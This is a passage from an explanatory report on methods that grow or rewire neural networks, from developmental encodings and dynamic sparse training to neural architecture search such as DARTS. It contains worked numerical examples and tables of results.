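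De Garis wrote the grid's rules by hand. The two-dimensional version took 11,000 rules because trails could collide in so many ways, and he expected the three-dimensional version to need about 150,000. In two dimensions, the method evolved circuits that produced a sine wave or detected the velocity of a moving line. De Garis saw the two-dimensional version mainly as a feasibility test, since trails in a plane can't avoid colliding.

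He expected faster hardware to bring the breakthrough. One machine then in development might update a hundred billion cells per second, enough to test 100 candidates over 100 generations in about a minute. He believed the breakthrough was less than a year away, or at most a few years.

The forecast about speed was roughly right. In *ATR's "CAM-Brain Machine" (CBM) and Artificial Brains*, De Garis, Korkin and Shimohara describe special hardware that evolves a circuit of about 1,000 units in around a second. It could store up to 32,000 circuits, totaling 40 million units. In the abstract of a talk, *ATR's Billion Neuron Artificial Brain Project*, de Garis reported circuits with 10 million units and still expected to reach a billion on time. But after six and a half years the maximum was 75 million units, or 7.5% of the target, according to what appears to be a project description reposted by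 a reader of the technology site Slashdot.

ATR closed the laboratory in February 2001. De Garis had moved to Starlab, a research company in Brussels that went bankrupt the same year. He published his last CAM-Brain paper in 2002.

Even the 75 million figure measures only the hardware's capacity, not the abilities of a brain built from the circuits. People had to specify each circuit's function and decide how the circuits would connect. To fill the 32,000 places, they would have needed thousands of useful functions and a way to score each one. Faster evolution did not reduce that work, so a machine with a billion units would have required even more of it.

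### Neural Developmental Programs, cycle by cycle

Najarro and colleagues grew much smaller networks, including the pole-balancing one described earlier. The program that runs in each unit, called a Neural Developmental Program (NDP), consists of three small neural networks. Each unit also has a state, a list of numbers that changes during growth. In the version trained by evolution, one growth cycle has these steps:

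1. **Message passing.** Each unit updates its state using the states of its neighbours. The number of updates equals the largest number of connections that separates any two units, so information from each unit can reach all the others.
2. **Replication.** A small network reads each unit's state and determines whether the unit produces another. The new unit connects to its parent and to the parent's immediate neighbours. Its starting state is an average of the states of the units it came from.
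3. **Edge weights.** Another small network takes the states of two units and returns the weight of the connection between them.
4. **Pruning.** If the researchers have switched this option on, connections with weights below a threshold disappear.

The pole-balancing network grew from 1 unit to 2, 4, 5 and then 10. Because a unit can produce at most one other unit per cycle, the first unit must have replicated, then both units, then only one of the four, and finally all five. In the third cycle, the rules therefore had to produce a different result in one unit than in the other three, although all four were running the same program.

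The NDP for this task, known as CartPole, had 162 parameters, or adjustable numbers. A second NDP, with 868 parameters, grew a controller for Lunar Lander, where a spacecraft must land gently on uneven ground. The controller had 16 units and 78 connections, and it scored 116 on average over 100 landings, with a standard deviation of 124. An average of 200 counts as solving the task. The controller often landed well but was unreliable. Another NDP, with 14 parameters, grew a network of four units and seven connections that solved XOR.

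In all three cases, the genome was larger than the network it grew, which is the opposite of a genomic bottleneck. The CartPole genome used 162 numbers to produce 33 weights, the Lunar Lander genome 868 to produce 78, and the XOR genome 14 to produce 7. The size of an NDP doesn't depend on how long growth lasts, so it could in principle produce a network larger than itself. Connections in these networks work in both directions, so n units can have at most n(n + 1)/2 of them, including connections from a unit to itself. The Lunar Lander network would therefore need at least 42 units for its weights to outnumber the genome's 868 parameters.

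Simply growing for longer did not always help. Najarro and colleagues also built a version that gradient descent can train. It starts with every input connected to every output and adds one unit every second step. They trained it separately for different lengths of growth, with these average results:

| Growth steps | CartPole score (maximum 500) | Lunar Lander score (200 solves the task) | Accuracy on small digit images |
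|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 123 | 24 | 13% |
| 12 | 257 | 68 | 33% |
| 24 | 334 | 100 | 78% |
| 48 | 500 | 130 | 93% |
| 64 | 500 | 112 | 91% |
| 128 | 500 | 110 | not tested |

Growth helped for up to 48 steps. After that, the CartPole score had no room to improve and the Lunar Lander score fell. Najarro and colleagues suggest that a more complex network may not help with the task, or that the simple way new units connect may prevent the network from using them. The NDP also could not learn when to stop growing. These genomes had more than 11,000 parameters, yet the largest network in the table had 77 units on the control tasks and 106 on the digits.

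### Why the units tend to become identical

Two units that run the same program, with the same state and the same surroundings, behave identically. So growth can produce different kinds of unit only if their states differ, but exchanging information with neighbours tends to remove those differences.

For example, three units in a row might start with states 0, 0 and 6, and each repeatedly replace its state with the average of its own and its neighbours' states. After one step, the states are 0, 2 and 3. After two steps, they are about 1, 1.7 and 2.5, and after three, about 1.3, 1.7 and 2.1. The difference between the end units' states halves at each step, from 6 to 3, 1.5 and 0.75. If the units become identical, either all of them replicate or none do, and all their connections get the same weight.

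An NDP can learn more complicated updates than averaging, so it could in theory keep the units distinct. But *Growing Artificial Neural Networks for Control* (Nisioti, Plantec and colleagues, 2024) reports that the units' states became identical early in growth. The weights then either grew extremely large or shrank almost to zero.

Nisioti and colleagues divided each unit's state into a part that changes during growth and a fixed part that new units inherit from their parent. They also changed the starting network, which now has one unit for each input and output of the task, each with a different fixed part. As a result, the network always contains several distinct lineages.

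The other change, lateral inhibition, comes from biology. When a unit changes its state, produces a new unit or updates a connection, its neighbours can't take the same kind of action for the next two growth steps, so they don't all change at once. In tests without the fixed labels, lateral inhibition kept the states diverse; without it, the diversity disappeared within the first few steps.

The researchers tested the method on four simulated control tasks, including HalfCheetah and Ant, a four-legged walker. Growth lasted 15 steps and produced networks of up to 100 units. The NDP learned all four tasks when it had the fixed labels but made no progress on any of them without the labels.

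But growth brought no measurable advantage over a simpler indirect encoding, in which every unit has a unique label and a small network sets all the weights in one step. Nisioti and colleagues found no statistically significant differences in performance between the NDP and this encoding, although with only three training runs per method, the test could have missed a modest difference. A direct encoding of a 100-unit network learned HalfCheetah and Ant much faster than either method. The labels solved the problem of identical units by supplying differences at the start that the growth rules had failed to create or maintain.

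### Growth guided by chemical gradients

Embryos also have to turn similar cells into different ones. In 1952, Turing showed mathematically how chemicals that react and spread through tissue can form patterns from an almost uniform start. *MorphoNAS* (Glybovets and Medvid, 2025) used this idea to grow neural networks.

A MorphoNAS network grows on a grid whose opposite edges join up. The grid starts with a single progenitor cell, similar to a stem cell, and no chemicals. In each step, the cells release chemicals called morphogens, which spread across the grid and can suppress one another. A progenitor divides or turns into a unit if the local concentration of a morphogen passes a threshold. The two changes have different thresholds, so the result depends on where the cell is.

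Units then extend fibres towards higher concentrations. When a fibre reaches another unit, it forms a connection if the concentration there is high enough. The initial weight is

w = max(0.01, c/(1 + d))

where c is the morphogen concentration at the target and d is the distance between the two units. With a concentration of 0.9 and a distance of 2, the weight is 0.9/3 = 0.3. The formula never gives a negative weight, so one unit can't inhibit another in the way that the hidden unit did in the XOR network.

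The genome sets how quickly each chemical, or morphogen, forms and spreads, how strongly the morphogens suppress each other, and where the thresholds lie. It doesn't describe any individual unit or connection. *Activity-Dependent Plasticity in Morphogenetically-Grown Recurrent Networks* (Medvid, Valenia and Glybovets, 2026) reports that a genome with three morphogens has 54 parameters. Growth involves no randomness, so the same genome always grows the same network.

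Glybovets and Medvid first tested whether evolution could find genomes for networks of a given size. Each of 20 targets specified the number of units, the number of connections and the number of units with no incoming connection. Evolution hit every target at least once in 20 attempts, but it hit one target, with 30 units and 232 connections, only five times. Matching these three totals is also much easier than producing a particular wiring.

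The next test was CartPole, on a 10 × 10 grid that limited the network to 100 units. In 94 of 100 runs, the initial population of 500 random genomes already contained a perfect controller, so those runs needed no evolution. Most of these controllers filled the whole grid. When the researchers penalised networks with many connections, 39 runs produced perfect controllers with six units and 33 produced ones with seven. Six is the minimum, since the task has four inputs and two outputs. CartPole can therefore be solved with no hidden units, which makes it a poor test of whether growth can produce useful structure.

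Medvid and colleagues measured how common working genomes are by growing networks from 50,000 random genomes and testing them on CartPole, which has a maximum score of 500. Of these networks, 95.3% were weak controllers, scoring below 200, and only 769 (1.5%) scored at least 475. At that rate, a random population of 500 genomes would contain about eight working ones on average, which explains why most of the earlier runs succeeded immediately.

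The 1.5% is low compared with an earlier finding, cited by Glybovets and Medvid, that more than 3% of networks with random weights can control CartPole. The two figures come from different networks and scoring rules, so they are only roughly comparable, but they provide no evidence that growth from random chemical rules favours good controllers. On Acrobot, a harder task in which a two-part arm has to swing upwards, 89.7% of 5,000 random genomes produced non-functional networks and 1.7% solved the task. Letting the weights change after growth improved many of the competent CartPole controllers but did not make the weak ones competent.

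### Growing a connectome

Some researchers have started from a real connectome, a map of the connections in a nervous system, and looked for growth rules that could produce it. In a 2026 project, they trained a neural cellular automaton to reproduce data on the paths of nerve fibres in the mouse brain, then compared its internal states with gene activity at the same locations. The automaton outperformed a simple linear model with no growth process, but only when they restricted the automaton's size. This fits the idea that compact rules are closer to the biological ones, though reproducing the paths of fibres doesn't show that the resulting network can do anything.

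*Learning Time-Varying Connectomes for Stable Behavior Across Development* (Fehrman, Morra and Naumann, 2026) examines whether one set of rules can produce a working network at every age. A young animal has to find food and avoid danger while its brain is still growing, but with most developmental encodings, researchers test the network only after it has stopped growing.

One study added age as an input to the CPPN in HyperNEAT, so the function could give a connection one weight in a young network and another in an older one. A second output determined whether the connection existed at all. One model, loosely based on a fish, grew from 80 to 164 internal units, and the other, arranged in a ring, grew from 20 to 296. The simulated animals had to turn and swim with moving stripes, or swim towards a light.

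Functions evolved only for the youngest network usually failed as the network grew, and functions evolved only for the oldest failed at earlier ages. Evolving one function to work at three ages was often enough for good performance at the ages in between, especially on the stripes task. Some controllers relied on the units added later, while others did just as well when Fehrman and colleagues removed them.

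HyperNEAT's main attraction is that the same function can wire a network of any size. The function always returns weights for a larger network, but these failures show that the larger network may not work. The units also moved and responded more quickly with age, so size was not the only difficulty. Even when the researchers left out the later units, the functions evolved for the youngest network failed.

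In this experiment, only the function that set the connections evolved. Fehrman and colleagues designed the growth itself, deciding when each unit would appear, where it would go and which regions could connect.

### How small the grown networks are

All the grown networks that have succeeded at a task are tiny. The NDPs of Najarro and colleagues produced at most 106 units, those of Nisioti and colleagues at most 100, and MorphoNAS at most 100 for CartPole. The ring model, with 296 internal units, is about the size of the nervous system of *C. elegans*. The human brain has over 300 million times as many neurons. CAM-Brain's hardware could hold far more units, but they would have formed thousands of separate circuits that people had to connect. Shuvaev and colleagues compressed networks with up to a few million weights, but those networks weren't grown.

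The small networks in these experiments are a limited test of compact rules, because the argument for such rules depends on scale. A genome could not list every connection in a human brain, but it can easily list those in a network of 100 units. At that size, growth adds a complicated step between the genome and the network, and evolution has to find rules whose effects are hard to predict. It is therefore unsurprising that direct encoding did as well or better in the comparison by Nisioti and colleagues, who expect growth to help only on larger tasks.

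Larger networks wouldn't necessarily need larger genomes, since the same rules can run for more steps or on a bigger grid. But it is hard to find rules that remain useful as the network grows. Evaluating a candidate also requires growing and testing the entire network, so each trial takes more computation as the networks get larger. A convincing test would need a task that small networks can't solve, a genome much smaller than the network, and a comparison with a direct or one-step encoding given the same computing budget.

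## Can a network rewire itself while it learns?

Most of the grown networks in the previous section stopped growing before they started their task, whereas brains keep rewiring into adulthood. *Rewiring of adult neural networks* (Fauth, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that strong connections between brain cells last longer than weak ones. Modellers have paid little attention to rewiring, partly because removing a connection has the same immediate effect as setting its weight to zero. Fauth and colleagues reply that the effects may differ later, and that connections use energy, so a brain can't maintain every possible one.

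Engineers have similar reasons to change a network's wiring during training. Smaller networks take less computation to train, and nobody knows in advance exactly how many units or which connections a task needs.

### Adding one hidden unit at a time

Scott Fahlman and Christian Lebiere introduced cascade-correlation in 1990. Training begins with the inputs connected directly to the outputs. When the error stops falling, the algorithm trains several candidate units that receive all the inputs but do not yet affect the outputs. It adjusts each candidate's incoming weights so its activity follows the network's remaining error as closely as possible. The algorithm then adds the best candidate to the network, freezes that unit's incoming weights, and retrains the weights into the outputs. Later candidates also receive the activity of earlier hidden units, so the units form a cascade.

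In the XOR task, for example, training without a hidden unit ends with both weights at 1/3. The remaining error (the correct answer minus the output) is 0 when both inputs are off, 2/3 when only one is on, and −2/3 when both are on. A candidate's score is the size of the covariance between its activity and this error, added up over the four cases. A candidate that copies one input scores 1/3, while the unit required to solve the task, which is on only when both inputs are on, scores 5/6.

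Freezing the earlier units keeps each round of training simple, but it also prevents them from adapting to the units that arrive later.

### Splitting a unit without changing the output

Net2Net (2015) enlarges a trained network without changing what it computes, so the larger network doesn't have to start training from scratch. It can do this by splitting a unit in two. Both copies keep the original's incoming weights and divide its outgoing weights between them.

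In the hand-built XOR network, the hidden unit is on only when both inputs are on, and it connects to the output with weight −2. After the unit splits in two, each copy still receives both inputs with weight 1, but connects to the output with weight −1. When both inputs are on, the output is 1 + 1 − 1 − 1 = 0, as before. In the other cases both copies are off.

Two identical copies also receive identical gradients, so they would never learn different functions. Adding a little noise fixes this. If one copy's weight on a becomes 1.01, the output changes by at most 0.01, and further training can make the copies diverge.

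Splitting requires an existing unit, so it can't create a new layer. Another option is to add a unit whose incoming or outgoing weights are all zero. The unit has no effect at first, but it can start learning if the weights on its other side are not zero.

### Using gradients to place new units

In *GradMax*, Evci, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2022) tried to make a new unit learn as fast as possible by setting its incoming weights to zero and choosing outgoing weights that give the incoming ones the largest possible gradient.

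Suppose the new unit receives input from unit j and sends its output to several units i. For each pair, GradMax calculates

Mᵢⱼ = average of (slope of the error at unit i × activity of unit j)

If vᵢ is the new unit's outgoing weight to unit i, the slope for its incoming weight from j is the sum of vᵢMᵢⱼ over all i. The outgoing weights need a fixed overall length, since otherwise larger weights would always give a steeper slope. With one sending unit, two receiving units and M values of 0.3 and 0.4, the best outgoing weights of length 1 are 0.6 and 0.8, which give a slope of 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.5. With many sending units, a standard matrix calculation called singular value decomposition finds the best weights.

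The same calculation could help decide where to add a unit. If the M values elsewhere in the network were 0.06 and 0.08, the steepest possible slope there would be only 0.1, so the first place would be more promising. Evci and colleagues suggested this use but did not test it. In their experiments, the network grew at times and places set by a fixed schedule.

GradMax adds units to a network during training. In a test where networks learned to imitate another network with 50 hidden units, one that grew from 25 to 50 units with GradMax reached about the same training error as one that had all 50 from the start, while using 75% as much computation. In a smaller version with ten hidden units, every growth method tested fell short of training the full network from scratch.

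GradMax can also fail to detect that a new unit would help, because a unit with incoming weights near zero initially behaves like a linear function. In the XOR network with both weights at 1/3, the products of error and input sum to zero over the four cases, so M is zero for both inputs. GradMax would find no useful direction there, even though the network needs another unit. Cascade-correlation avoids this problem by training candidate units before installing them.

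### Growing language models in stages

In language models, growth usually means adding whole layers. Bu (2025), in *Scaling depth capacity via zero/one-layer model expansion*, trained a model with no layers between its input and output stages for 80% of the training steps, then expanded it to 60 layers for the rest. The model grew from 0.15 billion to 7 billion weights. Training cost is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the number of steps, so relative to 7 for the full model, the cost was

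0.8 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 7 = 1.52

That saves about 78%. The final error was within 0.2% of the error of a 60-layer model trained for the same number of steps.

The error jumped when the model expanded, but the training before the expansion had still helped. Bu trained a smaller full-depth model for only as many steps as the grown model had after its expansion, and this model ended with a clearly higher error than the grown one.

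Bu also found a conflict between preserving the output and learning quickly. If all the weights in a new layer are zero, the output doesn't change, but the layer receives no gradient and can't learn. Random layers, or copies of an existing layer, disturbed the output but worked better in the long run.

Growth can also affect how a model uses its layers. In ordinary language models, many of the later layers contribute little to the output. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) reports that gradual growth makes better use of them. The pattern in image models is less clear. *Growing to See* (2026) found that grown models got better results on later tasks with less computation, but skipping many of the later layers disturbed their internal activity less than that of fixed-depth models.

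These savings are large, but people chose the final architecture and when to expand the network, so staged growth is mainly a more efficient way to train an existing design.

### Replacing weak connections

Dynamic sparse training changes the connections between a network's units but keeps the units fixed. The network starts with only a fraction of the possible connections, and this fraction is called its density. At regular intervals, the algorithm removes the weakest connections and adds the same number elsewhere.

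For example, a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million possible connections. At a density of 10%, 100,000 of them are active. An update that replaces a fifth of these removes the 20,000 with the lowest importance scores, usually the smallest weights, and activates 20,000 others, so the total stays at 100,000.

The two best-known methods differ in how they choose new connections. Sparse Evolutionary Training (SET, 2018) picks them at random. RigL (2020) calculates the slope each missing connection would have at a weight of zero and activates the connections with the steepest slopes. It can do this because the software keeps a place for every possible connection.

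Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Memory-Efficient LLM Training with Dynamic Sparsity* that both methods worked poorly for training language models. The error jumped after every update. The cause was Adam, a common version of gradient descent that adjusts the size of each weight's steps using running averages of its past slopes and their squares.

A new connection has no past slopes, so both averages start at zero. With the usual settings, after one step with slope g, the first average is 0.1g and the second is 0.001g². Adam divides the first by the square root of the second, so the size of the step is

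α × 0.1/√0.001 ≈ 3.16α

where α is the learning rate, which sets the general size of the steps. An established weight usually moves by less than α, because its slopes partly cancel. The least experienced connections therefore made the largest changes.

Xiao and colleagues removed this error by restarting Adam's step count for each new connection. They also raised the new connection's learning rate gradually over ten steps, and divided the learning rate by the square root of the density, which doubles it at a density of 25%. They call the combined method SMET. The table shows results for a model with 350 million possible weights. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

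| Method | Perplexity at 50% density | Perplexity at 10% density |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse wiring that never changes | 22.90 | 27.44 |
| RigL | 25.75 | 29.90 |
| SET | 24.71 | 28.96 |
| SET with gentler first steps | 22.52 | 27.67 |
| SMET with RigL's choice of connections | 22.52 | 26.50 |
| SMET with random choice | 21.61 | 25.85 |

Without the corrections, rewiring did worse than fixed wiring. Gentler first steps brought it about level, and the larger learning rate put it ahead. But the network with fixed wiring apparently didn't get the larger learning rate, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the final advantage came from rewiring. Choosing connections by their slopes worked worse than choosing them at random.

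SMET performed only slightly worse than dense training, in which every possible connection is active. For a model with a billion possible weights, SMET reached a perplexity of 15.61, compared with 15.56 for the dense model. It also saved memory by storing slopes and running averages only for active connections.

### Sparse models when text runs short

Sparse networks may have a larger advantage when developers run out of new text and have to reuse what they have. Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Data Is Scarce*, trained 500 language models with different sizes, densities and amounts of text, using SET's random choice of connections. They then fitted a formula for the error. Part of it estimates how much new text the repeated text is worth:

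D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the amount of distinct text, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and R* measures how slowly the repeats lose their value. R* was 4.4 for dense models and about 6.9 for models at 50% density. Eight passes through the text (R = 7) are therefore as useful as one pass through about 4.5 times as much distinct text for a dense model, and about 5.4 times as much for the sparse one.

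With 1.3 billion tokens of distinct text, the formula predicts that a sparse model with 0.68 billion active weights can match the best dense model, which has 2.6 billion, using about an eighth of the training FLOPs. With more text, it predicts that a sparse model could need as little as a tenth, but its largest case, 130 billion tokens, has 50 times as much distinct text as any of the experiments.

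These savings count only operations on active connections. The sparse model in the first example has about 40% of the possible connections, so a computer that also processed the missing ones would do 2.5 times as much work, and the eightfold saving would shrink to about threefold. Wu and colleagues compared the sparse models with dense ones, not with sparse models whose wiring stayed fixed, so the benefit may come from having fewer connections rather than from changing them.

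### Why computer chips penalise irregular wiring

GPUs work best on regular blocks of numbers, which makes NEAT hard to run efficiently and also affects sparse networks. In a dense layer, the GPU can load each block into fast memory and use every number in it many times. But in a layer with irregular wiring, the existing weights are scattered across the table of possible connections.

The simplest solution is a mask, which stores the missing weights as zeros. The chip still multiplies by these zeros, so a layer at 10% density takes about as long as a full one. Storing only the existing weights avoids the wasted multiplications, but each weight then needs a record of its position, and the chip has to collect the matching inputs from scattered places in memory. Some units also have more connections than others, which can leave part of the chip idle. These inefficiencies can cancel most of the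 theoretical tenfold saving.

Several methods make the wiring more regular:

- **Blocks:** Xiao and colleagues added and removed whole blocks of connections. At 10% density, even fairly large blocks raised a billion-weight model's perplexity by only about one point.
- **Diagonals:** *Dynamic Sparse Training of Diagonally Sparse Networks* (2025) arranges the connections along diagonals of the table and uses GPU code written for this pattern. The code ran faster than standard code for sparse tables with the same number of weights. In a small language model with 90% of its connections missing, perplexity was up to 2.57 points worse than with RigL's irregular wiring.
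- **Smaller tables:** Sui, Mohapatra and colleagues (2026), in *BARTER*, physically shrink and enlarge the tables as capacity moves between layers, so ordinary dense code can process them. Parts of training ran up to 6.29 times as fast as with masks, and peak memory use fell by up to 81.3%. The tests used image models.

Each of these methods gains speed by restricting which connections can change independently. BARTER, for instance, can move capacity between layers, but it can't change each connection independently, as a mask allows. Removing this trade-off would require hardware that runs freely rewired networks efficiently.

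### Letting local activity add and remove units

Dynamic sparse training normally keeps the number of connections fixed. Other methods let the network's size change in response to signals from individual units or connections.

*Self-Motivated Growing Neural Network for Adaptive Architecture via Local Structural Plasticity* (Jia and Zhou, 2025) describes a method that changes a network's connections while gradient descent trains its weights. If a connection's weight moves up and down by large amounts without settling on a trend, the method adds a new unit beside the connection, with a weak connection in and a weak connection out. Unlike NEAT, it leaves the original connection active. It also adds some random connections and removes connections whose weights are small and have stopped changing.

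The networks started with no hidden units and learned to imitate larger networks that could already do CartPole, Acrobot and Lunar Lander. With pruning, they ended with an average of 84, 119 and 140 parameters, respectively. Without it, they reached similar scores but kept growing past the size they needed, to 6,128, 6,761 and 16,707 parameters. On Lunar Lander, a fixed network with twice as many parameters as the pruned one eventually scored slightly higher.

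*FlowGenesis* instead compares each unit's average activity across successive batches of training examples. It splits a unit in two if its activity changes a lot, and removes a unit if its activity is both steady and low. Networks that started with 20, 40, 80 or 160 units all ended with about 51 to 62 when they learned to classify pictures of clothing. Networks trained on colour photographs or news articles also ended with about 60 units, whatever their initial size.

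There is only weak evidence that the networks discover how many units they need. Networks trained on three different tasks ended up almost the same size, which suggests that the settings of the rules matter at least as much as the task. Splitting the eligible units with the smallest changes, instead of those with the largest, made little difference to size or accuracy. Shuffling the activity measurements among the units before pruning also made little difference. The network's size seems to depend more on the balance between adding and removing units than on which units the rules choose.

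The method was more useful when a network had to learn a series of tasks. Across 50 small image-classification tasks, *FlowGenesis* used 34% fewer parameters than a system that gave every task 60 units, with the same average accuracy of 71%. Each task had its own set of units, frozen after training, so later tasks could not overwrite what the network had learned. The network also received a label identifying the current task.

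### Rewiring over a lifetime

Plantec and colleagues evolved the rules for rewiring, which people wrote in the methods above. Their Lifelong Neural Developmental Program (LNDP) extends the earlier NDPs by letting the network change during the task.

Each unit has a state of eight numbers, and each connection has a state of four, the first of which is its weight. At every step, the units update their states using their own activity and information from the rest of the network. Each connection then updates its state using the latest reward and the states and activity of its two units. One small network takes the states of two units and returns the probability of adding a connection between them. Another takes a connection's state and returns the probability of removing that connection. All units and connections share the same rules.

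The network has either 32 or 64 units throughout. Units can lose all their connections, but the rules can't create new units.

Before the task begins, the network can also go through 100 steps of spontaneous activity, an idea borrowed from developing brains. Its inputs receive random signals that fluctuate around an average, and evolution tunes the signals' statistics. During this phase, the same rules change the weights and connections, without any reward or information from the task.

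The benefit of rewiring depended on the task:

- **CartPole:** Networks that could change only their weights failed completely, while those that could also rewire found good solutions. The task was harder than usual because each network started with random or no connections and had to work out what its inputs and outputs did. If the pole fell early, the network also had less time to learn.
- **Foraging:** When the food kept switching sides, populations with rewiring had higher average scores, although the best individuals did about equally well.
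- **Acrobot:** Rewiring made no significant difference, except that it lowered the average when networks started fully connected.
- **Pendulum:** Only a few runs succeeded, and all of them used rewiring and started almost empty.

The rules with rewiring had 1,854 adjustable parameters and those without had 1,468, so the extra parameters could explain some of the advantage.

Spontaneous activity before any experience of the task gave the CartPole networks some skill on their first attempt. But when Plantec and colleagues extended evolution from 10,000 to 50,000 generations, they found rules that could organise a network during the first attempt without this earlier phase. In many cases, most changes took place in a short early period and then almost stopped, even though the networks could rewire for their whole lives.

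### When learning helps a grown network

Medvid and colleagues tested a simpler kind of change on networks that MorphoNAS had grown with simulated chemicals. The wiring stayed fixed, but each weight w changed during the task:

Δw = ηxy − λw

Here x and y are the activities of the two connected units, η sets the strength and direction of learning, and λ makes the weight decay. A positive η strengthens the connection between units that are active together, which is called Hebbian learning, while a negative η weakens it. With activities of 0.5 and 0.8, a weight of 0.3, η = −0.01 and λ = 0.01, the weight falls by 0.007.

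The researchers tried 75 combinations of η and λ on each of the 50,000 random CartPole networks from the previous section. Most of the networks had scored below 200, and even the best combination for each of these added only 2.2 points on average. For networks that had scored between 350 and 450, the best combination added 60.6 points, and 93% of these networks improved.

No single setting suited every network, and the wrong one could make a good network much worse. If all the networks in the 350–450 group shared the best single setting, they would lose 86% of the possible gain, leaving a gain of about 8 points. Negative values of η generally worked better for competent networks, probably because they kept the weights from growing out of control.

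Plasticity was more useful when conditions changed. In one test, gravity doubled partway through the task without warning. Networks that could adjust their weights performed better, and turning plasticity on only when gravity changed preserved about two-thirds of the benefit.

Medvid and colleagues also compared the grown networks with random ones that had the same numbers of units and connections as competent grown networks. Of the random networks, 0.56% were competent, compared with 4.7% of the grown ones. This is better evidence for the value of chemical growth than the rough comparison in the previous section, although the two groups also had different patterns of weights.

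Finally, the researchers used evolution to set η and λ together with the growth rules. This did not improve the final scores. On CartPole, every version quickly reached the maximum score, so the task was too easy to reveal a difference. On Acrobot, versions with and without plasticity did equally well under constant conditions. When part of the arm suddenly became heavier, the version with evolved plasticity did slightly worse and took about three times as many generations to reach a good score. Wiring that tolerated the heavier arm was easier to evolve than wiring and a learning rule that worked well together.

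## How does automated architecture search work, and how much does it gain?

The methods described so far mostly add or remove individual units and connections. Neural architecture search (NAS) usually works with larger pieces, such as whole layers, and uses gradient descent to set the weights.

### The three parts of a search

Surveys such as *Neural Architecture Search* (2018) divide NAS into three parts. The search space is the set of possible architectures. The search method picks which one to try next. The performance estimate gauges how well each candidate works, ideally without a full training run, which can take hours or days.

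White, Safari and colleagues (2023), in a later survey also titled *Neural Architecture Search*, express the goal as two nested problems:

choose a to minimise L_val(w\*(a), a), where w\*(a) minimises L_train(w, a)

Here a is an architecture and w is its weights. L_train is the error on the training examples, and L_val is the error on separate validation examples. For each architecture, gradient descent finds weights that fit the training examples. The search then compares architectures on the validation examples, because comparing them on the training examples would favour architectures that merely memorise the training data.

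### How large is a search space?

Many of the best-known searches looked for convolutional networks, whose layers slide small filters across an image. Good hand-designed networks of this kind often repeat one block many times, so searches since 2018 have often designed only a small block, called a cell, while people decide how many copies to stack.

A standard example is the search space in *DARTS* (Liu, Simonyan and Yang, 2018). Each cell has two inputs and four internal nodes in a fixed order. Each node takes two earlier results, applies one of seven operations to each, and adds the outputs. The operations include several convolutions, pooling (which summarises each small patch of the image by its largest or average value) and a skip connection, which passes its input on unchanged.

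The first node has only one possible pair of earlier results. The second has three to choose from, the third six and the fourth ten. Each node also has 7 × 7 = 49 combinations of operations, so the number of possible cells is

1 × 3 × 6 × 10 × 49⁴ ≈ 10⁹

The network uses two kinds of cell, one that preserves the size of the image and one that halves it, which gives (10⁹)² = 10¹⁸ architectures. Testing one per second would take about 30 billion years. All of them are stacks of small convolutional cells, so none is a transformer. According to White and colleagues, a narrow space full of good designs is easier to search, but the search is less likely to find anything new.

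### A network that designs networks

Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, trained one neural network, the controller, to design others. The controller generated each architecture as a list of choices, such as the height, width and number of the filters in each layer. The system built the network, trained it on CIFAR-10 and calculated a reward from its accuracy on 5,000 validation images. Reinforcement learning then made the controller's choices more likely if the reward was above a running average, and less likely if it was below.

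The search trained 12,800 networks, up to 800 at a time on 800 GPUs. White and colleagues put the duration at two weeks, which comes to 11,200 GPU-days. With some human help, the search roughly matched the best human designs. Its best network had an error of 4.47%, which fell to 3.65% after the researchers added 40 filters to every layer. A comparable hand-designed network had an error of 3.74%, although another version of it reached 3.46%.

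### Evolution that removes the oldest

*Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (Real, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2018) describes an algorithm that keeps a population of 100 architectures. At each step, the algorithm draws 25 at random, copies the most accurate one and usually makes one small change to the copy, either to an operation or to where an operation gets its input. It then trains the new network, adds it to the population and removes the oldest member, even if that is the most accurate.

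The algorithm removes the oldest network because training involves luck. If it removed the worst instead, a network with one lucky score could remain and produce offspring for the rest of the search. Because every network is eventually removed, an architecture can survive only through copies that score well when trained again. Real and colleagues tested this explanation on an artificial problem where noise was the only difficulty, and removing the oldest worked better.

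One experiment compared evolution, reinforcement learning and random search on the same set of possible networks, running each method five times. Every run tested 20,000 networks and took 450 GPUs about a week. Evolution improved fastest at first, reinforcement learning eventually reached similar accuracy, and both did better than random search.

On ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories, the best evolved design reached 82.8% accuracy. The best hand-designed network in the comparison reached 81.5% at a similar size. Enlarging the evolved network to 469 million weights raised its accuracy to 83.9%, a gain almost as large as the one from the search.

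### DARTS and the blended network

DARTS made the search much cheaper by replacing the choice between operations with a blend. During the search, every link in a cell applies all the candidate operations at once, including a "zero" operation that stands for no connection. The link's output is

ō(x) = Σ pₒ × o(x), where pₒ = exp(αₒ) / Σ exp(αₒ′)

Each operation o has an adjustable number αₒ. The second formula, called a softmax, turns these numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. For example, if three operations have α values of 1, 0 and 0, their shares are about 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21. The shares change smoothly, so gradient descent can adjust them.

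All the α values start at zero, so every operation has an equal share. The algorithm alternates between adjusting α on the validation examples and adjusting the weights on the training examples. In principle, DARTS should fully retrain the weights after every change to α, but it approximates this with a single training step. At the end, it keeps the two strongest links into each node, with one operation on each, and trains the resulting network from scratch.

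In the XOR example, gradient descent could not add a missing connection. DARTS avoids this problem by starting with every connection the designers allow. When Liu and colleagues fitted α and the weights to the same data, instead of using separate validation examples, the error rose from 2.76% to 4.16%, worse than their random-search baseline.

The table compares search methods on CIFAR-10. ENAS, also from 2018, saved time by training one large network that contained all the candidates, so the candidates shared its weights. All the final networks had between 2.8 and 4.6 million weights.

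| Method | Search cost in GPU-days | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning (NASNet-A) | 2,000 | 2.65% |
| Regularised evolution (AmoebaNet-B) | 3,150 | 2.55% |
| ENAS | 0.5 | 2.89% |
| DARTS | 4 | 2.76% |
| Best of 24 random architectures | 4 | 3.29% |

DARTS came within 0.21 points of evolution at about 1/800 of the cost.

### When the search chooses to do nothing

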